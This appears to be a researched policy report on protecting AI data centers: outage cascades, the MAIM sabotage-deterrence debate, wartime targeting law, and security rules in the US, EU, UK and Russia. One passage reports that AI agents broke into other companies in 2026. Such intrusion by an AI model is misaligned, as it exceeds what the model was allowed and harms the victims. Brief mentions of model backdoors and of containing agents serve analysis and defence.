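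Moving to a large cloud company can make sense for each customer, because the company is probably better at running servers. But if thousands of customers choose the same company, they can all fail on the same day. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) applies this argument to AI models. Banks that build their services on the same few models share a dependency that no single bank can see in full or fix alone. A backdoor in one of those models could affect all the banks, even if each bank's own security were excellent.

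The first failures in a cascade may do so little harm that nobody notices the danger. *SPARC* (2026) examines what happens to internet traffic as network sites fail one after another. When Amsterdam fails, most of its traffic moves to nearby cities with little delay, and losing London and Frankfurt as well changes little. When Paris also fails, the added delay for the slower connections jumps from about 15 to 107 milliseconds. An operator who measured only delay would get almost no warning before losing the last nearby alternative.

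### How well have such cascades been measured?

Measurements of the AWS outage differ widely, partly because they count different things. Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received more than 11 million user reports about over 2,500 companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon Cloud Outage Takes Down Many Online Services Around the World*. TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025) cites a year-end report by the technology company Ookla that put the number above 17 million. These are complaints, so a popular game can produce more of them than a hospital system.

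Insurance analysts at CyberCube estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. They thought the outage had affected more than 2,000 large organisations and possibly 70,000 organisations in total, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage*. Another analytics company, Parametrix, put direct losses for US companies at $500 million to $650 million. It told the insurance news site Artemis that lost opportunities and downtime may have cost billions worldwide. Insured losses are lower because policies have deductibles and limits, and many companies have no cover for outages.

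Data on losses are scarce, so analysts rely on models. Lopez and Nkameni build on a rule from the insurance market Lloyd's, under which a company loses 1/365 of its yearly revenue for each day it can't operate. They add the time it takes to start a backup plan, the share of losses that continue under that plan, and a recovery period in which losses fall steadily to zero.

A company with annual revenue of $365 million that depends entirely on one cloud provider would lose $625,000 in a 15-hour outage and another $500,000 during a day of recovery. If a backup plan starts after six hours and prevents 60 percent of further losses, the total falls from $1.125 million to $600,000. This calculation is useful for comparing preparations, but it counts every hour of lost revenue equally, even though a shop may sell the same goods the next day. It also leaves out harm that isn't measured in revenue,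 such as what a patient may suffer after missing urgent treatment.

The AWS outage also began by accident, and no one interfered while engineers repaired the system. An attacker might wait for a busy day, damage the recovery tools first and strike again during the repairs. No major cloud company has suffered a comparable attack, so estimates of the damage are largely guesswork.

Data centers and utilities can also depend on each other. Dave Wulf, a former US homeland security official, told Bloomberg Government that an attack on a water system or substation could take down a data center that other critical infrastructure relies on. If the attacked utility used AI services from that data center, it might lose them just when it needed them for repairs. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had planned to study how data center failures could spread to sectors such as healthcare, but a partial government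 shutdown had halted that work by April 2026.

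## Would states sabotage each other's AI, and could they be deterred?

A government that feared a rival's AI could attack the rival's power supply, chips, software or training data. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments would do this, and that the prospect of sabotage could discourage a dangerous race. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

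### The argument for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are concerned with superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. They think a state could reach it through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better ones. A lead of a few months might then become overwhelming.

If only one country had such AI, it might develop weapons that made its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals would also be in danger. They could not rely on its promises of good behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that Russia, for example, would take no comfort in American assurances.

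Rivals also have the means to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest data centers are hard to bury because they give off so much heat, that most developers have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Each government therefore knows that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage, so it is better off holding back or negotiating.

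The attacks would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on its rival to follow the rival's progress and prepare for later steps. It would then covertly sabotage training runs, launch open cyberattacks, strike data centers or their power plants, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the rival a chance to back down, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI.

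Covert sabotage is a poor warning, however, because the victim may blame a defective chip. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it doesn't know who sabotaged its project.

### Would a government know when to act?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare the theory with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a state developing it may never do anything that clearly justifies an attack.

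Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest treating a recursion as the red line that would trigger sabotage. MIRI objects that this leaves almost no margin for error, and that a model built for ordinary programming also becomes better at AI research. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge from a distance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, and that inspections would make earlier red lines possible. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to get countries to accept inspections, but without inspections a government can't tell when to carry out the threat.

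Hendrycks and Khoja also defend some vagueness about red lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a recursion could begin inside a company with no outward sign. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over red lines. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger it is meant to prevent.

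Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state might also hide its computers underground or spread them over many sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) agree that secret data centers may be hard to find. They would track AI chips instead, since only a narrow supply chain produces them. Inspectors could count the chips, or each chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer from elsewhere.

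Inspectors might have to watch sites with only about 5,000 chips, because several such sites could train a large model together. All of this requires access to the other country's chips or data centers, so it would help two governments that had already agreed on limits much more than a government trying to watch an unwilling rival.

### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

A developer that notices sabotage can go back to the last good checkpoint and lose only the work since then. MIRI also notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI chips are spread over different sites and owners, so an attacker would struggle to hit them all. Tabletop exercises partly reflect what their designers believe, but in the ones MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other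 and slowed progress without ever stopping it.

Sabotage would have to be very reliable to deter a state that stands to gain far more from winning the AI race than it would lose if its project failed. If winning is worth ten times that loss, the state still gains on average by racing unless sabotage succeeds more than about 91 percent of the time. If winning is worth a hundred times the loss, the threshold is about 99 percent.

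A rival with less reliable methods can raise the stakes by threatening the racing state's wider economy or armed forces as well as its AI project. If the state would lose as much from failure as it would gain from victory, a 50 percent chance of sabotage would be enough to deter it. But MIRI considers these broader threats far more likely to escalate. A lower chance of sabotage might deter cautious leaders, since governments often avoid gambles that look good on average.

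Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise the related problem that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it destroyed, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats are useful even then, because they push the state towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. Threats also expose the intentions of a state that refuses all negotiation. This is a weaker claim than saying that neither side would race, and it makes MAIM a way to slow a rival and gain some years for diplomacy.

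MAIM also conflicts with ordinary security because it requires each side's projects to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden them in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Yet RAND recommends isolated networks and sealed buildings to stop thieves, and these would also keep out many saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects could resist cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone and be dangerously unstable.

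Theft may be safer than a strike for the state that is behind. A comment defending the theory under Wildeford and Delaney's article counts stealing weights as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between rivals. If so, better protection of weights could make a strike more tempting. Weights still need protection because criminal groups could steal them too, but a government securing its AI should expect rivals to look for other methods.

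### The danger of escalation

The threat of retaliation can also deter a saboteur. The 2018 US nuclear policy left open the option of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might risk American dominance through AI rather than risk a nuclear war.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear first strike as worthwhile only if the prize is larger than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the attacker's loss from the attempt itself, π the chance of disarming the enemy, and D the damage from retaliation. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 10 percent chance of success needs a prize of more than 910. At 90 percent, a prize of just over 12 is enough. Fear of retaliation therefore deters a first strike as long as the enemy's weapons would probably survive. For a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI),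 AI that can match people at most intellectual work, the paper assumes that the winner dominates completely and the loser can't strike back.

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because the rival acts before the project is finished. That answers the objection about the loser, but not Wildeford and Delaney's point that the saboteur would be attacking a country that still has its nuclear weapons.

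The theory's defenders also argue that the race itself creates the danger, with or without MAIM. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites a war game in which the trailing states regularly went to war. The leader might also fight. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states would go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves or deny them to others.

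Some critics would rather make sabotage less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience is useful whichever forecast about AI is right, since spare power and distant backups also help after a fire.

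Restraint is harder to prove. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the rules that a leading state's AI systems follow, but notes that current training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour. MIRI prefers to keep red lines but draw them much earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centers. Governments could monitor these activities more easily, but they would have to give up or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

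### The Maryland and Sandia model

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model how two states might degrade each other's AI. Clancy is at the University of Maryland and Naugle is at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They assume that AI will become an instrument of national power, that states will compete over it, and that they may use diplomatic, economic and military measures to control access to it. Their model therefore can't be used to test whether states will compete in this way.

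It is a diagram of causes and effects on three scales: the server cabinet, the data center and the nation. Growth in AI raises demand for chips, electricity, water, datasets and skilled staff. Shortages prompt investment, which adds capacity only after a delay. Each state can expand its own resources or damage its rival's. It can do that damage with drones, cyberattacks, economic pressure or campaigns that stir up local opposition to data centers and the power projects they need.

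Clancy and Naugle measure national power partly by computing speed, in zettaFLOPS. Each cabinet in their model holds 32 GPUs and performs 128 petaFLOPS (128 quadrillion calculations a second), so one zettaFLOPS would take about 7,800 cabinets. They also count a country's frontier models, and define its AI sovereignty as the share of its computing and models that it controls.

The most useful idea is that the scarcest resource limits how much computing a country can do. Suppose a country has enough chips for 10 zettaFLOPS but enough electricity for only 6. Destroying 30 percent of the chips would not reduce its computing at first, because the remaining chips could still use all the electricity. Destroying 30 percent of the electricity supply would cut computing to 4.2 zettaFLOPS. Clancy and Naugle don't calculate such effects. Their charts of future growth are sketches, and they leave numerical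 simulation for later.

They also leave out data poisoning, improvements in efficiency and tampering with chip supplies. Efficiency matters a great deal because it can offset the effects of sabotage. If better methods continued to halve, every eight months, the computing power a model needs, a country that lost 30 percent of its computing power could make up the loss in about four months, although its rivals would be improving too.

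The model also does not show which attacks a state would choose, or when fear of retaliation would stop it. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* concludes that an adversary would mostly use cyber methods first. That may be right, but Clancy and Naugle do not rank the methods.

### What the attacks of 2026 add

About a month after its drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf, Iran warned that it considered US companies there to be military targets, naming Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Nvidia, Boeing and Palantir. It then threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data center in the UAE, which is linked to OpenAI. Clancy and Naugle report that Iran did not follow through. Fear of retaliation may have stopped it, but so may air defences or a change of plan, or Iran may have been bluffing.

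The strikes support one premise of MAIM, that cheap weapons can disable expensive data centers. They are much weaker evidence that states would attack to prevent a rival's AI lead. Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already fighting when they struck, so they didn't have to decide whether stopping an AI project was worth starting a war. Their targets supported banks, shops, telephone networks and, at Yandex, some AI training. Nobody has shown that fear of superintelligence played any part. None of the countries they hit in these attacks was close to a decisive lead in AI.

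The UAE's reaction fits the critics' view better than it fits the theory. It began to consider dispersed and underground sites, which would be harder to attack, and did not give up its AI plans.

Hendrycks and Khoja offer a closer comparison, the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That effort was preventive, but its target was a weaker country without nuclear weapons. MIRI asked in 2025 why governments were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, beyond limiting chip exports. One possible answer is that no project frightens them enough yet. Another is that successful covert sabotage would stay secret.

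In September 2026 the US think tank CNAS raised the possibility of striking Chinese data centers in the event of a surprise Chinese breakthrough, to keep China from reaching AGI first, according to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). The proposal is not evidence that the US government plans such an attack.

### When is a data center a lawful target?

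Once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict binds both sides, whoever started it. Its main rules on what may be attacked are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but customary international law binds them to much the same basic rules.

Armed forces may attack an object only if it is a **military objective**, meaning that it makes an effective contribution to military action and that destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A data center that runs an army's targeting software can meet this test even if most of its customers are banks. The advantage shrinks if the software would move to another site, so the backup copies that protect a cloud service can weaken the legal case for bombing one of its data centers.

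An attack on a military objective must also satisfy **proportionality**. It is unlawful if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Commanders have no formula for this and must judge from what they know before the attack.

The rules on **precautions** require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose methods that reduce harm to civilians. For example, cutting one building's power might achieve as much as bombing a campus. The defending state also has a duty to keep military objectives apart from civilians as far as it can. Putting military systems in a separate building would help, but governments often rent space in the same commercial clouds that civilians use.

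Iran's public statements fit these rules badly. An attacker has to check a target's role before striking, but the news agency Fars said Iran had targeted Amazon's Bahrain site to find out how it supported US forces. Naming whole companies isn't enough either, because the test applies to each building, and an engineer doesn't become a lawful target by working for Microsoft. A particular Gulf data center could still have been a military objective, but outsiders don't know what was running there.

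Lawyers disagree about how broad the definition is. The US Defense Department's law of war manual allows attacks on objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, which can include important sources of income. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the link between such objects and military action too remote. Under the American view, a data center that kept a country's oil exports running might meet the definition.

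They also dispute which civilian losses count. If patients die because a hospital loses its records, many lawyers would count the deaths that the attacker could have foreseen, while American doctrine gives less weight to remote effects. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data is not an "object" under the present rules. Others reply that this would leave essential civilian records with too little protection. The dispute over data matters most when an attacker deletes files without damaging equipment, because the servers themselves are certainly objects.

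In peacetime, a state considering preventive sabotage is bound by the United Nations Charter, which forbids the use of force except with the Security Council's approval or in self-defence against an armed attack. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a danger that might develop later. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and they expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes. Under current law, training a model is not an armed attack, so a missile strike on a training site would be very hard to justify. Covert interference that destroys nothing might not count as a use of force, though it could still violate the other state's sovereignty.

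## Who must protect AI infrastructure, and what do the rules require?

Contracts and national rules determine how well a company must guard a data center, but they leave gaps where one company's duties end and another's begin. The law of armed conflict limits what an attacker may do to a data center but doesn't set security requirements for companies.

### Who looks after what

| Party | What it usually controls |
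|---|---|
| Landlord | Building, guards, backup power, cooling |
| Cloud provider | Servers, firmware, cluster software, administrators' access |
| AI developer | Weights, training data, code, AI agents |
| Customer | Its own accounts, access keys and backups |
| Utility | Electricity or water supply up to the site |
| State | Air defence, police, intelligence warnings, the rules themselves |

One company can fill several of these roles. Google owns data centers, rents out computers and develops models, while a small developer may rent everything it uses.

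An article on the legal site Mondaq argues that operators remain responsible for power, cooling and building controls whatever the lease says, because tenants aren't allowed to touch that equipment. Guo and Tomlinson's draft for the US standards institute NIST treats security as a duty that operators, tenants and model owners share. But most of its measures fall to operators, as the law firm Wiley points out in *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, published on Mondaq.

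### One attack on the cooling, followed through the contracts

Suppose a hacker steals a chiller technician's password, logs in remotely and stops the cooling in a rented hall where a developer is training a model.

The landlord's engineers can restart the chillers by hand, but the password belonged to another company, so they can't find out on their own how the hacker got it. They may also treat the stoppage as an ordinary fault for the first few hours.

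The cloud provider's servers slow down and switch off. The provider urgently needs to know whether an intruder is still in the building's network, because the same network may control the door locks. The lease determines how soon the landlord has to tell the provider.

The developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint. It also has to find out whether the attacker tampered with the model, but the evidence is in logs that belong to the landlord and the cloud provider, and the developer may have no contract with the landlord. Participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents, which more than 400 people joined, asked for clear responsibilities across vendors and access to useful evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

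If the same hall also runs finished models, the users of those models lose service. Users' contracts often give them only a credit on a future bill, which may be far less than the business they lose.

When a data center's demand for power suddenly drops, its electricity company sees the change. In the United States, that company may have to follow mandatory security standards for its part of the grid, but the data center has no equivalent standards to follow. The same gap exists for water. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has separate protocols for water and for information technology, but no federal body covers the link between them, according to the American Security Project.

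Countries differ on who must report cyber incidents to the government. Under CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, critical infrastructure companies will have to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours once CISA's final rule takes effect. In the European Union, a data center's landlord and the cloud provider may each have to send a first warning within 24 hours.

### The main rules compared

| Rule | Main duty | Whom it covers | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
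|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST draft SP 800-239 (US) | None; it recommends measures | Anyone who chooses to use it | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | None |
| White House accord (US) | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Six companies | The auditors, with a federal overseer | None in law |
| NIS2 directive (EU) | Manage risks, report serious incidents | Mainly medium and large companies, including data center and cloud providers | National authorities | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
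| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK, as introduced) | Manage risks, report serious incidents | Data centers of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 if they serve only their owner | Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the technology department | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
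| Decree 604 (Russia) | Protect critical facilities and repair them promptly | Almost any business | President and government | Temporary loss of control over the company's property |

### The United States relies on guidance and contracts

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Almost a year later, the American Security Project found that nobody had produced them. NIST published its draft SP 800-239 the following month as a first response.

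Guo and Tomlinson make six groups of recommendations. Operators should guard the access zone closely and log customers' requests together with the model's answers. They should monitor how people use data and models, and adopt "zero trust", which requires every user, device and program to prove its identity repeatedly, even inside the network. People should approve critical actions. Training should survive faults, for example by recalculating only the part of a step that a failed server lost, without going back to a checkpoint. Designers should build in security and the means of checking it, so that a site can continuously show customers and regulators whether it complies.

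The draft describes itself as groundwork for later guidelines, so it doesn't yet give auditors a list of requirements. The public could comment on it until 25 September 2026. It leaves power and cooling controls, buildings, suppliers and staff to a companion project. NIST put all of those subjects on the agenda of a workshop on AI data centers, but a workshop is only an early step towards a standard. The draft therefore covers the effects of a chiller attack on a training run, but mostly not the attack itself.

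The Foundation for American Innovation suggests starting from NIST's controls for high-impact government systems until a full standard exists, and recording where AI hardware needs different controls. RAND took a similar approach in its SL3 standard for protecting model weights.

Voluntary guidance can become binding through contracts. Wiley notes that US government contractors already have to follow some NIST publications, and thinks the same could happen with this guidance. Cloud services that host federal AI systems must meet the physical security rules of FedRAMP, a government programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. The American Security Project says that private data centers with no federal work don't have to meet those rules, and that no general federal rule requires background checks on their staff.

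Defence law also sets security rules mainly through purchasing. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks that include physical security and insiders, and to add the framework to its contracts. Section 1543 requires a study, due by December 2026, of how to deter cyberattacks on military data systems and the infrastructure that supports them. Neither section sets rules for companies that don't sell to the military.

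No US agency has overall charge of data center security. A 2024 presidential memorandum, NSM-22, names 16 critical infrastructure sectors and a lead agency for each. New America reads the memorandum as covering data centers. A data center can fall under several sectors and answer to a different agency in each. The American Security Project complains that AI data centers have no sector of their own and wants Congress to create a seventeenth for them. It also notes that a law protecting companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats lapsed in September 2025, and that Congress then extended it only until 30 September 2026.

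Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes promises of internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies, are not among the six signatories. An auditor could still be useful if its findings were public, because a company that ignored them would risk its reputation.

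The ten practices for AI incidents that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October are also voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they include notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. NIST also plans to expand its general incident response guide to cover AI, according to MeriTalk.

### Europe sets duties for the site and for the model

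NIS2 is an EU directive, so each member state had to write it into national law. Many missed the October 2024 deadline. Companies must protect their computer systems and the physical surroundings of those systems against all kinds of hazards, including fire and intrusion. They must also consider their suppliers' security. After the first warning of a serious incident, they must send the authorities a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month after that. Managers can be personally liable for failures.

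In the cooling attack, these duties would apply to both the landlord and the cloud provider. They might not apply to a developer that trains models in its own building, because the directive's definition of a data center service excludes data centers that a company runs for its own purposes.

The AI Act partly fills that gap. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Their developers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, whoever owns the building. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission fine developers from August 2026.

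"Adequate" is vague, so the EU published a code of practice in July 2025 that developers can follow to show compliance. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. This is close to the aim of RAND's SL3. They need defences against top state hackers only if they should expect such an attack. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, but the Act still binds it, so it must show compliance in some other way.

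ETSI, a European standards body, has published more detailed requirements in TS 104 033, a specification for the computers that run AI. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that the specification forbids remote logins to the most powerful administrator accounts, requires isolation between customers who share accelerators, and calls for a way to resume training after a cyberattack. Requirements like these are optional unless a law refers to them, but a buyer can put them in a contract and test whether they are met.

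### The UK has named data centers critical, but duties need a law

The British government declared data centers critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation gives operators more help from the security services and government support in an emergency, but it doesn't require them to do anything.

Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, operators would also have to report a serious incident within 24 hours, provide details within 72, and warn customers it was likely to harm. Such a warning would help the cloud provider in the cooling example, which otherwise depends on its lease to receive one. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers and supervise them directly, which might include the company whose technician lost the password. These duties would start only after Parliament passes the bill and ministers bring the relevant parts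 into force.

Unlike NIS2, the bill covers large in-house sites. Its 10-megawatt threshold would include any cluster big enough to train a leading model, though Britain has few such clusters.

### Russia threatens to take control

President Vladimir Putin signed Decree 604 on 24 August 2026, during a Ukrainian drone campaign against refineries and warehouses. The decree lets the state place a company's property under temporary administration if the company fails to secure critical infrastructure, defends it ineffectively against drones or repairs it too slowly. The government acts on the president's instruction. By default, the federal property agency takes over all the owner's powers except the right to sell, according to Morgan Lewis' *Russia’s President Adopts New Decree on Forced Takeover of Businesses* (2026).

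The decree doesn't name data centers, but it covers communications facilities. Market participants told Kommersant that it applies to large data centers (*Стойки за ценой не постоят*, 2026, in Russian). One source said that data center designs didn't normally include protection from air attack until recently.

First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said the decree was not nationalisation and would not be used widely, according to Reuters' *Putin allows Russia to take control of infrastructure deemed vulnerable* (2026). On 3 September he said the state had not yet taken over any company under it, Infox reported. His assurances don't limit the state's power under the decree, and the law firm Morgan Lewis warns that its terms are vague enough to put even compliant businesses at risk. Under an earlier decree with the same mechanism, about two thirds of the companies seized went to administrators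 other than the property agency, often Russian commercial groups. A data center owner might therefore lose control to a competitor.

After the October strikes on Yandex, Russia issued a decree, in force since 2 November, that requires private operators to reserve 10 percent of their space and computing capacity. If a government commission asks for that capacity, operators must hand it over within a day, at a price the commission caps. The commission can also allow the temporary use of computers abroad with the consent of the FSB, the security service, according to CNews' *Путин обязал частные ЦОДы резервировать 10% мощностей для экстренных нужд* (2026). This is a narrow exception to Russia's preference for keeping data at home.

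The digital ministry reportedly warned operators that those who had not reserved the capacity by 12 November could face temporary administration under Decree 604. CNews attributes this to the newspaper Vedomosti, which cited unnamed sources. The ministry said on 10 November that it was still working out the measures. Operators without free space would have to disconnect existing customers, and the ministry plans to treat this as force majeure, which normally excuses a company from fulfilling its contracts. Customers could then lose their servers without compensation, even if drones had not attacked the data center they use.

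The reserve is also expensive if it stays empty. An operator that sets aside a tenth of its capacity has to build about 11 percent more to serve the same customers (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). CNews says new sites take seven to eight years to pay for themselves, so operators may postpone some projects.

### Why companies may spend too little

A company usually pays for all of its security but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a better chiller control system costs a landlord $100,000 a year and prevents one 15-hour outage every five years, or three hours a year on average. If each hour of outage costs the landlord $6,000, the cloud provider $60,000 and the provider's customers $300,000, the yearly benefits are as follows.

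| Who benefits | Saving per year |
|---|---|
| Landlord | $18,000 |
| Cloud provider | $180,000 |
| Customers | $900,000 |

The landlord would lose money by buying the system, although it is worth almost $1.1 million a year to all the parties combined. The cloud provider could solve this by paying the landlord to install it, but only if the provider knows about the weakness and can check the repair. Thousands of customers can't easily organise such a deal.

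Theft has similar effects. A developer whose weights are stolen loses some of its lead, but others are also harmed if criminals use the model to attack hospitals.

Pressure to open quickly makes the problem worse. Opening a data center three months earlier brings in customers at once, but a company that spends those months on shielding and staff checks may never learn whether they prevented anything. Former OpenAI employees accused their managers of putting speed ahead of security.

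Protecting AI data centers may cost little compared with building them. The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs another $500 billion of investment in AI computing by 2030 and $2 billion in cyber and physical defences, or 0.4 percent of that amount. The think tank advocates such spending, and the $2 billion figure seems low if it is meant to cover protection from the most capable states. But if the estimate is roughly right, lack of money doesn't explain why basic protections are missing.

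Companies do suffer from their own outages. Yandex withdrew its 2026 financial forecasts after the drone strikes, according to the Russian magazine Profile's *Путин обязал частные дата-центры резервировать 10% мощностей для поддержки российских ресурсов*. Yandex also said, the magazine reports, that its three AI supercomputers were undamaged and had been moved to backup sites, which contradicts earlier reports that they might be out of service. The prospect of such losses gives operators a strong reason to prepare, though it was not enough in Yandex's case.

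### What insurance leaves out

Insurance could improve security if insurers charged careless operators more. This works best for fires and ordinary break-ins, which are common enough for insurers to price. Standard property policies usually exclude war, so an operator may need separate political violence cover to insure a data center against missile strikes, and that cover is expensive or unavailable near the fighting.

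Cyberattacks by states are harder to classify. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the United States attributed to Russia, cost the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion. Its property insurers refused to pay, citing their war exclusions. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in early 2024. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function.

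These exclusions are reasonable, because one attack could bankrupt an insurer by producing claims from thousands of customers at once. But they also mean that operators don't pay higher premiums for ignoring the largest risks. When an excluded loss occurs, it falls on the operator, its customers or the state. For American-owned sites abroad, the American Security Project says no legal framework defines what the US government owes the owners or who is liable if a conflict shuts the sites down.

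### The case against binding rules

Rules can go out of date before they take effect. If a regulator had required error correction on every shared GPU in 2025, the GPUThor attack would have undermined the rule by August 2026. A company could have complied and still been vulnerable, and its managers might have felt less need to do more.

Fixed compliance costs also weigh more on small companies. If audits and paperwork cost $500,000 a year, they take 10 percent of revenue at a host that earns $5 million and 0.01 percent at one that earns $5 billion. Some small hosts would close or sell to larger competitors, and a country would lose the kind of variety among providers that has helped keep Ukraine online.

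A company can also satisfy an auditor without becoming safer. Google would have passed an audit that checked only whether protections existed, even while Linwei Ding was copying its documents.

By contrast, Russia's decree sets no checklist, so an operator can't tell how much protection is enough. Even with a checklist, a private company could do little against a large drone attack. According to The Insider, market participants thought the digital ministry's later advice on drone protection would be effective but raise prices.

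These objections are strongest against long lists of required products and weaker against a duty to restore service within a set time and prove it with regular drills, because that duty lets operators change their methods as attacks change. According to Mondaq, regulators already expect defined recovery times for critical services. Size thresholds such as those in NIS2 and the British bill spare the smallest companies. But a small landlord may have one very important tenant, so the value of what a site holds is a better test than revenue.

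The case for reporting duties is the strongest. They cost little compared with rebuilding a site, and they don't depend on any particular technology. They provide evidence that neither an operator nor its insurer can collect alone, such as how often intruders reach cooling controls. The reports would need protection because attackers could use them. Very short deadlines can also pull engineers away from repairs. Requiring a brief warning first and a fuller report later, as NIS2 does, reduces that burden.
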